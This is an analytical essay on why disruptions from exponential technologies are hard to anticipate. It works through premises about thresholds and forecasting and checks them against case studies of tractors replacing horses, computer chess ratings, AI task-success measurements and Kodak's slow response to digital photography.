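# Why disruptions from exponential technologies are hard to anticipate

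## The argument and the terms it uses

An exponential technology improves in performance or price by about the same factor in each equal period, for example when its performance doubles every two years. Computer chips are the standard example. Writers on business and forecasting use the term mostly for technologies that seem to disappoint for years and then change an industry quickly. Often somebody warned of the change, although people commonly complain afterwards that nobody did, and sometimes they are right. A fairly simple argument explains why the change surprises people even when they were warned.

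The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) illustrates this pattern in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* with round figures for the growth of the internet. Over two years in the 1980s, the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected computers), and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and the public could hardly miss it. The network quadrupled both times, but it added 60,000 nodes in the first period and 60 million in the second.

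### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Performance improves by a roughly steady factor for a long time.
2. Usefulness depends on passing a threshold, so most of the improvement goes unnoticed and the effects then come fast.
3. People who judge a technology by its present usefulness extrapolate too low.
4. Data from the slow phase, the years before the technology passes the threshold, do not fix the date at which it will pass.
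5. Failed early promises discredit later warnings.

The conclusion is that the change surprises most people, even where someone forecast it.

The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, combines the first three premises in a parable. A man stays at home to guard his lake against lily pads, which double in number every few days. After months of waiting, they cover less than 1 percent of the water, so he goes on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. Seven doublings are enough to do this because they multiply the pads by 128. The pads kept doubling at the same rate while he was away, but he had judged the danger by how much open water he could see.

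The parable makes the forecaster's job look easier than it is, because it leaves out premise 4. The owner knew how big his lake was and could have worked out the date with a little counting. A technology forecaster usually doesn't know how good a new technology has to become before people switch to it. Suppose the doubling time is two years and the required level is known only to within a factor of sixteen. Sixteen is four doublings, so even a forecaster who understands exponential growth perfectly and knows it will continue can only narrow the date to an eight-year range.

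The argument's weak point is whether exponential improvement will continue. If improvement levels off below the threshold, the disruption never comes, and people were right to dismiss the technology. The slow phase can look much the same whether or not a takeoff follows. So the argument explains why takeoffs surprise people, but it gives no reason to think that any particular disappointing technology is about to take off.

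Premise 5 concerns what happens to warnings in the meantime. The journalist Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, describes a cycle in which an invention causes excitement, about ten years pass without much result, and sceptics dismiss it as hype just as it is about to spread. For example, Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802, but by the time George Stephenson began building his own in 1814, Ridley writes, most people considered the idea neat but impractical. Even people who notice an exponential trend can promise too much too early. Kurzweil's chapter in The Kurzweil Library describes investors who do this, as he thinks they did with railways in the 1830s and internet shares between 1997 and 2000. However, Ridley's cases are ones where the sceptics turned out to be wrong, and their record would look much better in a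 list of inventions that failed for good.

### Terms

*Exponential growth* multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, while one that starts at 1 and gains 1 every year reaches 11. The *doubling time* is the time the exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Growth of 41 percent a year gives a doubling time of two years. If the starting value is x₀ and the doubling time is T, the value after time t is x₀ · 2^(t/T).

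On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat at first and then steep, but where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. On a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances represent equal factors (the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100), the same growth is a straight line. Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no such point. If there is a date at which things start to change fast, something other than the curve must determine it.

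In this argument it comes from the *threshold*, the level of performance or price at which a technology becomes good enough to replace what people use now. If a delivery firm needs vans that can drive 200 kilometres, an electric van whose range goes from 25 to 50 to 100 kilometres is no use to it, and the next doubling makes the van a candidate for the whole fleet. The *slow phase* is the period of improvement below the threshold, in which little changes for users. The *takeoff* is the period of rapid change in use or effects after it. (In writing about AI, "takeoff" often means AI systems improving themselves. That is a different idea.)

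An *S-curve* grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a *ceiling*. The standard formula is the logistic curve, x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which x reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K). A quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling therefore still grows at 99 percent of its early rate, and in noisy data its growth is very hard to distinguish from an exponential.

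The last distinction is between *capability* (what a technology can do), *adoption* (how widely people use it) and *effect* (what its use changes). The economist Shane Greenstein gives an example in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). The company VideaHealth sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they were won over by a coloured overlay that they could show to patients, many of whom otherwise leave with a diagnosis and no filling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software finds 95 cavities in 100 (capability), one dentist in 20 uses it (adoption), and dentists as a whole fill 1 percent more cavities because of it (effect). The overlay could greatly increase adoption and effect without changing capability. The distinction also applies to AI models, whose capability is commonly measured by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled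 human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A longer time horizon is not by itself evidence of how many firms use the model or what has changed in them.

Premise 1 is about capability. The people who complain that nobody warned them are nearly always talking about effects.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is a cost curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, published figures on how the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer state Wright's conjecture that, for a given model and plant, cost decreases as a power function of the cumulative number produced, or cost = a · x^(−b), where x is the number built so far. If b is 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Economists now call this a learning curve, but Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit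 Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright carefully avoided that term, and that the idea of learning by whole organisations had been used in military procurement at least a decade earlier.

Wright's rule relates cost to cumulative production rather than to time. If cumulative production doubles every T years, cost falls by the same factor every T years, which is an exponential decline. If production growth slows, so does the fall in cost, even though the rule still holds. For any technology that follows Wright's curve, Premise 1 therefore depends on people continuing to buy more of it. Lafond and colleagues note that governments have often treated the relationship as causal and subsidised production to lower an industry's costs.

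In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted against time the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. That number was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry, he had drawn his line through five data points, from 1959 to 1964. Even in this famous case, the growth factor was only roughly steady. Kurzweil recounts that by the mid-1970s Moore was putting the doubling time at 24 months.

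The best-known line in this literature is a remark by Roy Amara, an engineer who in 1970 became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting group. He said that people "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. It is harder to establish where he said it. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008) gives that wording without a date or a source. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, reposted an email in which Richard Dalton of the institute credited the idea to Amara and mentioned that colleagues disagreed about the exact words. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984, told Ridley that he expects the first instance is in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, but he names no report. He recalls writing the remark in his research journals in the mid-1980s, and he adds that vaguer versions go back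 to the early 1900s.

The attribution is believable because people who worked with Amara agree on it, but it rests on their memory, and none of them cites a text in which Amara wrote the sentence. Variants have circulated under other people's names. The quotation site WIST (2023) traces one, which uses "two years" and "ten" in place of the short and long run, to the 1996 edition of Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead*.

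Amara's remark describes two errors without explaining them. Kurzweil repeats it without attribution and adds that people expect too much soon because they leave out necessary details, and too little later because they ignore exponential growth. Greenstein argues instead, in Digitopoly, that technologists underestimate friction in the short run, by which he means procurement rules, training, copyright law and users' habits. In the long run, they underestimate what accumulates once thousands of firms have worked around that friction. MP3 compression solved the technical problem of sending music over a network, but Napster, the early file-sharing service, had no licences or payment model, and the industry took about two decades to get from there to subscription streaming. This could have happened without exponential improvement in the technology. If Greenstein is right, a technology can disappoint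 early and surprise late even if premise 1 is false, so a case that fits Amara's remark is weak evidence for the rest of the argument.

Premise 3 draws most on Kurzweil, who calls the mistake the "intuitive linear view". He reasons that any short stretch of an exponential curve is close to a straight line, and people mostly remember the recent past, so they project the current pace forward. He illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, which is one large field's worth. By the end, he has 18 million trillion. Edge's *Exponential* traces the phrase "the second half of the chessboard" to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

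Kurzweil also claims more than the argument needs, since premise 1 requires only that improvement lasts until the threshold. He argues that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing, with computer speed per unit of cost doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. When one method runs out, he expects another to take over, as integrated circuits took over from separate transistors. The futurist Andrew Curry, in *We should beware "the lure of the exponential", suggests Andrew Curry*, objects that most technologies follow S-curves, and that people who write about exponential change mistake the steepest part of the S for a new normal. He treats Moore's law as a version of Wright's, driven by economies of scale and by learning, and observes that an industry eventually runs out of economies of scale. The cost of chip fabrication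 plants also grows exponentially, doubling with each new generation. Both men accept that a single method levels off, but they differ on whether a successor reliably arrives in time.

Kurzweil's 2005 chapter already used the word "deceptive". *Bold*, a business book by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler, made deception a phase in its framework, the Six Ds (digitalization, deception, disruption, demonetization, dematerialization and democratization). During this phase, growth goes mostly unnoticed because the numbers are so small. A digital camera that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04 megapixels seems to stay at zero, and in Diamandis's account disruption becomes visible once the doublings "break the whole-number barrier". That barrier depends on the unit, since the same camera went from 10,000 to 20,000 to 40,000 pixels. The camera didn't matter at that stage because its pictures were too poor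 to replace film, which is premise 2 again. A Big Think interview about the book also describes a social side to the phase, in which initial hype gives way to people dismissing the technology while it is still developing, which is close to premise 5.

### Three kinds of failure

"Why didn't anyone warn us?" can refer to three quite different situations.

In the first, nobody foresaw the change. Greenstein thinks the commercial internet of 2025 is an example, and he distrusts anyone who claims to have predicted it. He argues that no one in 1995 could have designed it, because the relevant knowledge did not exist in any one place and only came into being as firms and users experimented.

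In the second, people foresaw the change but not its date. Moore's 1965 article is an example. He correctly predicted that integrated circuits would lead to home computers and personal portable communications equipment, but he gave a year only for his forecast of the number of components. A reader in 1965 who believed him would still not have known whether to prepare for home computers in five years or in thirty. An *undated warning* is a forecast that states what will happen but not when, or gives only a wide range of dates.

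In the third, people foresaw the change, but those who could have acted did not listen. Diamandis tells the story of the film company Kodak mostly as a failure to understand exponentials, but concedes that Kodak knew the change was coming.

Each failure has a different cause in the argument. People who judge a technology by its present usefulness (premise 3) may not foresee the change at all. Those who do foresee it still can't tell from slow-phase data when it will happen (premise 4). And once a few promised dates have passed without the change, people are less likely to listen to a sound warning (premise 5). It matters which failure occurred, because better forecasting would help with the first but do little for the third. A single event can also involve all three failures for different people. For example, an engineer may have foreseen the change but not its date, the engineer's managers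 may have heard the warning and set it aside, and the customers may never have thought about it.

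## How steady improvement can produce a sudden change

According to premise 2, a change is sudden because improvement crosses a threshold, not because of the shape of the improvement curve. The algebra supports this, but the best-known examples fit it less neatly than they seem to. Premise 2 also omits how much thresholds vary between users, which determines how sudden the overall change is.

### Why an exponential has no knee

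If a quantity doubles every T years, its value s years from now will be 2^(s/T) times its value today. This factor doesn't depend on the starting date, so a chart covering the same number of years but starting later has the same shape, with only the units on the vertical axis changed. For example, on a chart of any twenty years of a quantity that doubles every two years, with the vertical axis running from zero to the final value, the line stays in the bottom 4 percent for the first ten years and covers the top half in the last two.

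Kevin Kelly used this property against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium that he first posted about twenty years ago. Kurzweil had forecast a "singularity" around 2040, when machine intelligence would pass human intelligence and change would become too fast to foresee. One of his charts of the quickening pace of major historical events stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be happening that year. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and found the singularity happening then.

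An exponential curve crosses a fixed threshold, such as the pulling power of a horse or the strength of the best chess player, on the same date whatever scale the chart uses. Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves along with the observer, which is right about the curve by itself but not about the date it crosses a threshold.

### The arithmetic of overtaking

Suppose a new technology starts at 1 percent of a rival's performance and doubles every two years. Matching the rival takes a hundredfold improvement, which is log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years. After another 3.3 doublings, in less than 7 years, it is ten times as good as the rival. The pace never changes, since going from 1 percent to 10 percent also takes 3.3 doublings, but a buyer who wants the better product has no reason to pay attention to that early tenfold improvement.

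Steady improvement of any kind can produce a sudden change. A high jumper who gains a centimetre a year fails at the same bar for years and then clears it. Exponential growth shortens the time it takes to go from slightly worse than a rival to slightly better. If a second technology climbed from 1 percent of the rival's performance to parity in the same 13 years, but by equal yearly steps, it would need 2.7 years to get from 90 percent to 110 percent. The exponential one needs 7 months. After parity, the exponential technology takes less than 7 years to reach a tenfold lead over the rival, while the one improving by equal steps takes about 120.

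All this assumes that the rival does not improve. If the rival doubles every four years and the newcomer every two, the ratio between them doubles only every four years, and each of the exponential periods above becomes twice as long.

### Horses and tractors

*Horses* (2025), an essay by Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives three examples of technology overtaking a rival. In the first, Jones writes that "progress in engines was steady" but "equivalence to horses was sudden." By his account, steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by 20 percent a decade for 200 years, but had no effect on horses for the first 120. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

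An improvement of 20 percent a decade is a very slow exponential. It doubles performance every 38 years, and between 1930 and 1950 it would have made engines only 44 percent better. That gain could have replaced 90 percent of horses only if, for nearly every job horses did, the engine performance needed to replace them fell within this narrow range.

The farm census doesn't bear this out. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 census of agriculture, lists these totals for American farms:

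| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 3.0 |

The number of horses in the table fell 60 percent from 1930 to 1950, and 88 percent over the longer period from 1920 to 1959. The human population grew by about two thirds over those 39 years, so the number of horses per person fell 93 percent. Jones uses that figure elsewhere in the essay, for an unspecified period after 1920. From 1930 to 1950, however, the number of horses per person fell by only about two thirds. The table leaves out horses in towns, so it doesn't show how the total number of horses in the country changed.

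The number of horses and mules fell almost linearly, with farms losing roughly 500,000 to 630,000 animals a year in each of the four intervals after 1920. The percentage rate of loss rose mainly because fewer animals were left. Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news outlet, also calls the change gradual. It reports that farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, when the census first found more tractors than horses and mules. Over that period, the number of tractors doubled about every eight years.

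Engines had also taken over some of the horse's work long before 1930. By 1900, steam engines were threshing grain, and a very small number of farmers ploughed with them, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Animals supplied most of the power for other farm work, and their number was still growing.

After 1920 tractors replaced horses in a clear order, job by job. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that farmers first stopped using horses for the large machines that needed several animals at once. In 1956 horses still pulled the planters on about 12 percent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but they did only about 2 percent of the grain drilling. They lasted longest on small southern farms. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half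 for certain jobs, compared with mules. But a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford the tractor and its implements unless he also did paid work for his neighbours.

The regional figures in the census table show how much this mattered. From 1920 to 1950, the number of horses and mules fell by 82 percent in the five states from Ohio to Wisconsin, but by only 39 percent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, although farmers in both regions could buy the same tractors. Csorba also credits more versatile tractors with interchangeable equipment, the merging of small farms and the pull of jobs off the farm. So the shift from horses to tractors did involve thresholds, but there were many of them, and better engines were only one reason farmers crossed them.

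### Chess

Jones says computer chess improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90 percent.

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

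where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Setting E to 0.9 gives d = 400 · log₁₀(9), or about 382 points. To go from an expected score of 10 percent to one of 90 percent, a program must therefore climb from 382 points below its opponent to 382 above. That is 763 points, which takes just over 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years bring only 500 points, enough to go from about 19 percent to 81 percent. Jones speaks of games won, not of expected score, and since strong players draw often, winning 90 percent outright takes an even larger gap.

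His yearly rate is about right. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's long-running rating list starts in 1984 with a program at 1,631 points, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the leading program at 3,558 in July 2020. The average gain was a little over 50 points a year.

The dates are wrong, however. At the end of 2000, the top program on the Swedish list was rated 2,607. A human would have needed a rating of about 2,989 to score 90 percent against it, but the highest human rating on record is 2,882. Based on the list, a grandmaster rated 2,550 would have scored 90 percent against the top program around 1992 and 10 percent around 2007, which matches the fifteen-year gap the formula predicts.

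A constant yearly gain in Elo points is linear growth, so a fairly quick overtaking doesn't require an exponential. (One could object that the rating scale is itself logarithmic. A gain of 50 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by 1.33, so the same progress is linear in points and exponential in odds. The overtaking lasts fifteen years on either description.)

The computing power behind the ratings grew exponentially, but playing strength did not. The 2021 post reports an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish 8 played matches against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, repeated with less and less computation. Halving the computation lowered the rating by 14 points at about 17 million positions per move, and by 335 points at a few thousand. Each further doubling of computing power therefore tends to add less playing strength. The exact curve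 varies between programs, and a similar test of another engine, Houdini 3, gave a different one.

Chess programs took 15 years to overtake one player, but much longer to overtake all human players. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, dates the first program at human beginner level (about 800 points) to 1957 and the first rated above every human to 2006. The span is 49 years, although the 1957 date comes from an unsourced graph. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for the same range in the board game Go, but only 3 years for image classification to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

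### Questions at Anthropic

The third story in *Horses* is about Jones's own work. In 2024 he and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. In December Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He estimates that Claude costs a thousandth as much as he does.

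This is by far the fastest of his three cases, but also the narrowest, because it concerns one task at one company, which builds the model and has good reason to use it early. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), which describes the chart from the talk, reports a somewhat less abrupt change, in which answers by people decline gradually and answers by AI rise sharply from October 2024. Most of the growth was also new demand. If people answered 4,000 questions a month before, at least 26,000 of Claude's 30,000 were questions nobody had been asking colleagues. Jones says that answering questions was only part of his job, though he expects the rest to follow faster than it did for horses.

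### When thresholds differ

The main objection to premise 2 is that users and tasks have different thresholds, as the southern cotton farms did, and a technology passes them one at a time. Jones compares each technology with only one rival (the horse, the grandmaster or himself).

If the most demanding use needs S times the performance of the least demanding one, the technology needs log₂(S) doublings to get from the first threshold to the last. If performance doubles every T years, the transition takes T · log₂(S) years. When S is 1,000, that is about 10 doublings.

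| Spread of thresholds (S) | Doublings | If performance doubles every two years | If it doubles every four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 years | 4 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7 years | 13 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 13 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 years | 3.3 years |

If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling makes the technology viable for the same number of new uses. If the highest threshold is 1,000 times the lowest, each doubling adds about a tenth of the uses. Exponential improvement then produces change at a constant rate, with no takeoff. If most thresholds cluster in the middle of the range, the change starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

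So the objection is strong for a slow exponential and much weaker for a fast one. Twenty years is enough time for many workers to retire and for schools to change what they teach, but three years is shorter than many university degrees. The formula covers only what the technology can do, and delays in adoption add more time.

In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the advance of computers to water slowly flooding a landscape. Arithmetic and record-keeping were in the lowlands and flooded first, chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and the peaks were things like social interaction and hand-eye coordination. The water rises steadily, but anyone living at a particular height stays dry for years and then gets wet within a short time. People in the foothills can be surprised by a flood that people in the lowlands have known for decades. But if much of the land is at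 the same height, a small rise covers all of it at once.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) try to measure how sharply AI's success at a task depends on the task's length. They gave 41 language models more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. If AI arrives in crashing waves, success should be almost certain on tasks below some length and near zero above it, so that each new model suddenly takes over a band of longer tasks. If it comes as a rising tide, success should depend only weakly on length and improve at all lengths together.

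They found a rising tide. A task that takes a person ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. The best models went from 60 percent success on tasks of an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025, with similar gains on short and long tasks. In software and research tasks from the evaluation group METR, success falls off about four times as steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues think the likeliest reason is the kind of task, since METR's have more clearly right and wrong answers. (How errors build up over many steps probably matters as well.)

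The two slopes imply different speeds of improvement on a single task. Going from 10 to 90 percent, the same measure used for chess, would take about 12 years at the slope and pace that Mertens and colleagues report. With METR's slope, it would take about four and a half years if the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months.

The survey may understate how widely capability thresholds vary across tasks, or how fast models are improving. Its data stop in the third quarter of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The tasks had to fit into a single prompt, with all the necessary information supplied. The survey also included only tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10 percent of the time. This excludes the tasks with the highest thresholds, including purely physical work, so the full spread must be wider than the one measured.

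A gradual rise in success rates can still affect a particular user suddenly. A firm that must check every answer may save little at 60 percent success and not much more at 80. It may change how it works only when it can stop checking, say at 95 percent. At the survey's pace, going from 60 to 95 percent takes about seven years. Researchers would record steady progress throughout, but the firm would see little benefit until near the end.

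## Digital photography: what was forecast and what came as a surprise

Digital photography is the usual example of a disruption that a company should have seen coming. Eastman Kodak dominated amateur photography for about a century. One of its engineers built the first portable digital camera in 1975, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Kodak's managers had fairly good forecasts from the 1970s onwards, although the popular story is that they refused to believe digital cameras mattered. The forecasts were wrong on points that this story hardly mentions.

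### Sasson's camera

Steve Sasson was an electrical engineer about two years out of university when his supervisor suggested that he look for a use for the charge-coupled device, a new chip that turned light into electrical signals. He built a camera around one. According to The Star's *If only Kodak had phased out celluloid sooner* (2005), a news agency report, the camera weighed 8 pounds, was the size of a toaster and recorded black-and-white pictures on a cassette tape. Each picture had 10,000 pixels.

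In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson recalls demonstrating the camera to Kodak's managers in 1976. He photographed the people in the room and showed them the picture on a television. They asked why anybody would want to take pictures this way, and how long it would be before consumers could.

He didn't know, so he made a rough calculation. He asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would match 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him a million, or two million for colour. He then applied Moore's law and got an estimate of 15 to 20 years.

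Going from 10,000 pixels to 2 million is a 200-fold increase, which takes log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 doublings. If that takes 15 years, the number of pixels doubles every 2.0 years and reaches 2 million in 1990. If it takes 20 years, the number doubles every 2.6 years and reaches 2 million in 1995. Moore was using a two-year doubling time by the mid-1970s. If Sasson had used the yearly doubling from Moore's original article, he would have forecast 1983.

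The first mass-market digital camera that Kodak made, the QuickTake 100, went on sale under Apple's name in 1994. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a study of Kodak's decline, reports that Apple sold 80,000 in the first year. The date fell within Sasson's predicted range, but he calls the prediction lucky, with good reason. The QuickTake's resolution was far below the 2 million pixels on which he had based the date. Kodak's laboratories had already made a 1.4-million-pixel sensor in 1986, with 140 times the resolution of the 1975 camera, or a doubling about every 18 months. But the first camera that Kodak sold with this sensor cost at least $11,500 and had a 15-pound power supply. Resolution had improved faster than Sasson assumed, but prices had fallen more slowly, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

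Sasson forecast the features of digital cameras as well as a date. His 1976 technical report, quoted at length in an early draft of *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), describes a small colour camera that works in dim light, stores pictures on a removable memory and matches 110 film. People could send the pictures over ordinary communication lines. This is a good description of a consumer camera from around 2000.

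Kodak patented its digital camera but did not develop it for sale. Its managers doubted that customers wanted to see photographs on a television, and they thought the resolution was too low and the cost too high. These objections were all reasonable in 1976, and most still held fifteen years later. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, it is an oversimplification to say that Kodak hid the camera to protect its film business, partly because the product was not ready.

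### Two early forecasts and their thresholds

By 1978 Kodak had internal forecasts that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. The forecasts were successful, as digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. Vinokurova and Kapoor give the predicted date but not the assumptions behind it, so it is hard to say how much of this success was luck.

Kodak reconsidered the question in 1981, after Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic still camera with 279,300 pixels and an estimated price of $660. One of Kodak's largest photofinishing customers asked Vince Barabba, the company's head of market intelligence, whether it should worry. *How Kodak Failed* (2018), a repost of an article by the consultant Chunka Mui, describes the study Barabba then carried out with the chief executive's support. It covered the cost of digital equipment, the quality of images and prints, and how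 well cameras, displays and printers would work together. Barabba concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that few people would adopt it for some time, which gave Kodak roughly ten years to prepare. He expected a camera with a million pixels to be one of the important milestones.

Mui calls the study's conclusions remarkably accurate, and for the first ten years they were. However, American film sales kept rising until 2000, so anyone who expected film to collapse in the early 1990s would have been almost a decade too early. The account also relies on what Barabba said about his own work some thirty years later, in a book that Mui, a colleague of Barabba's, was recommending.

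Sasson and Barabba had different ideas of how good a digital camera needed to be, and other people at Kodak set the standard higher still. Vinokurova and Kapoor put a frame of 35 mm film, the format that serious amateurs used, at about 10 million pixels. Walter Fallon, then Kodak's chief executive, said in a 1982 speech that the company's newest film would hold about 18.5 million pixels in that format. The table projects Sasson's two growth rates forward to each standard.

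| Standard | Pixels needed | Doublings from 1975 | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barabba's milestone | 1 million | 6.6 | 1989–1993 |
| 110 film (Sasson) | 2 million | 7.6 | 1990–1995 |
| 35 mm film | 10 million | 10.0 | 1995–2002 |
| Newest film in 35 mm (Fallon) | 18.5 million | 10.9 | 1997–2004 |

The highest standard is 18.5 times the lowest, or just over four doublings. A forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly would still have been unsure of the date by 8 to 11 years, which is a real example of premise 4.

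Sasson's standard was probably the closest to what most customers needed. In the early 1980s, 80 percent of the film cameras in use cost less than $50 and took pictures comparable to those of a digital camera with a little over 2 million pixels. Kodak's managers measured digital cameras against 35 mm film, which was too demanding a standard for the typical customer. Their standard still gives dates closer to 2002 than Sasson's does, because something other than resolution was holding digital cameras back.

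### The slow phase

Sony needed six more years to bring the Mavica to market. When it went on sale in the United States in 1987, it had 380,000 pixels, 36 percent more than six years earlier, and cost $4,000, six times the original estimate. Over the same period, the best laboratory sensors passed a million pixels. A forecast based on Sony's camera would have been very different from one based on Kodak's laboratory work, even though both would have used accurate data.

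Sony had also expected different early customers. By the mid-1980s it was aiming the camera at newspapers, which cared less about image quality because they could send the pictures over a telephone line. Kodak's first digital camera for professional photographers followed in 1991. It cost $20,000 to $25,000, and Kodak sold 974 in four years.

Amateurs also had to wait for other products to improve. In their January draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) list what held up demand in the 1990s. Cameras that matched film still cost thousands of dollars in the middle of the decade. Some ran on ten AA batteries, which lasted about 70 pictures. Home computers needed more memory and faster processors to handle large image files, and in 1996 an inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print one colour page.

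While the farms in the previous section differed in their thresholds, each buyer of a digital camera had several thresholds at once. A family with no good way to view or print digital pictures would stay with film even if the camera was excellent, so better cameras had little effect on sales until the other parts of the system caught up. By then, some parts could be much better than they needed to be, so sales would take off faster. The takeoff is also harder to date, because the forecaster has to know when the slowest part will be ready.

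Kodak's leaders in the 1990s mostly expected digital photography to take over sooner than it did. George Fisher, who came from the electronics company Motorola in 1993 as chief executive, expected the digital business to start breaking even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said later, and when it did not, the company needed an interim strategy.

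The strategy included the Advanced Photo System, a new film format with some digital features, which Kodak sold as Advantix. Kodak developed it with four Japanese companies to make use of the years before digital cameras became competitive. They launched it in 1996 and hoped to sell eight million cameras in 1997, but sold fewer than half that many.

Some investors thought Kodak was giving too much attention to digital photography. In 1992 the securities analyst Ty Govatos complained of its "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he said was losing $200 million to $400 million a year. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) had quoted another analyst, Peter Enderlin, who listed film's technological obsolescence among the reasons to doubt Kodak could keep its high profit margins.

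By 1997, after years of disappointment, at least one industry leader had become cautious about digital photography. Gary DiCamillo, chief executive of the instant-camera maker Polaroid, did not expect anything major in the consumer market in the next two years, or perhaps even by 2000. Worldwide sales of digital cameras passed one million in 1999 and overtook sales of film cameras in 2002.

### How fast film fell

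Film sales in the United States peaked in 2000, at about 786 million rolls and 162 million single-use cameras. For 2011 the trade expected to sell about 20 million rolls and 31 million single-use cameras. Together, that is a fall from 948 million to 51 million, or roughly 23 percent a year, which halves sales every 2.6 years. Rolls alone fell faster, by about 28 percent a year.

In 2003 Kodak's chief executive, Dan Carp, said that film would not "fall off a cliff". In January 2004 the company forecast that film sales would decline by 10 to 12 percent, although sales figures at the time showed a decline of 16 to 19 percent. Sales falling by 11 percent a year take about six years to halve, compared with about three and a half years at 17.5 percent.

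Carp's remark is weak evidence of what he believed. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital camera division until 2003, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* that managers avoided talking publicly about the decline of film because they feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. The numerical forecast is better evidence, because a company gains little by publishing a figure that will prove wrong when the next year's sales are known.

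The speed mattered because Kodak could not shrink its factories in step with sales. Shih describes how the factories coated rolls of plastic 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, at 300 feet a minute. This was efficient only at high volume. Smaller batches raised the cost of each roll of film, and Kodak could not stockpile large batches because film expires. He remembers one type of film whose annual sales fell below a single production batch.

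Falling film sales also led to further declines. When Kodak discontinued a film, it pushed that film's users towards digital cameras, which left the factory with even less work. Retailers gave film less shelf space as sales fell. Digital cameras also saved the most money for the people who took the most pictures, so each early switch probably reduced film sales by more than an average customer's purchases.

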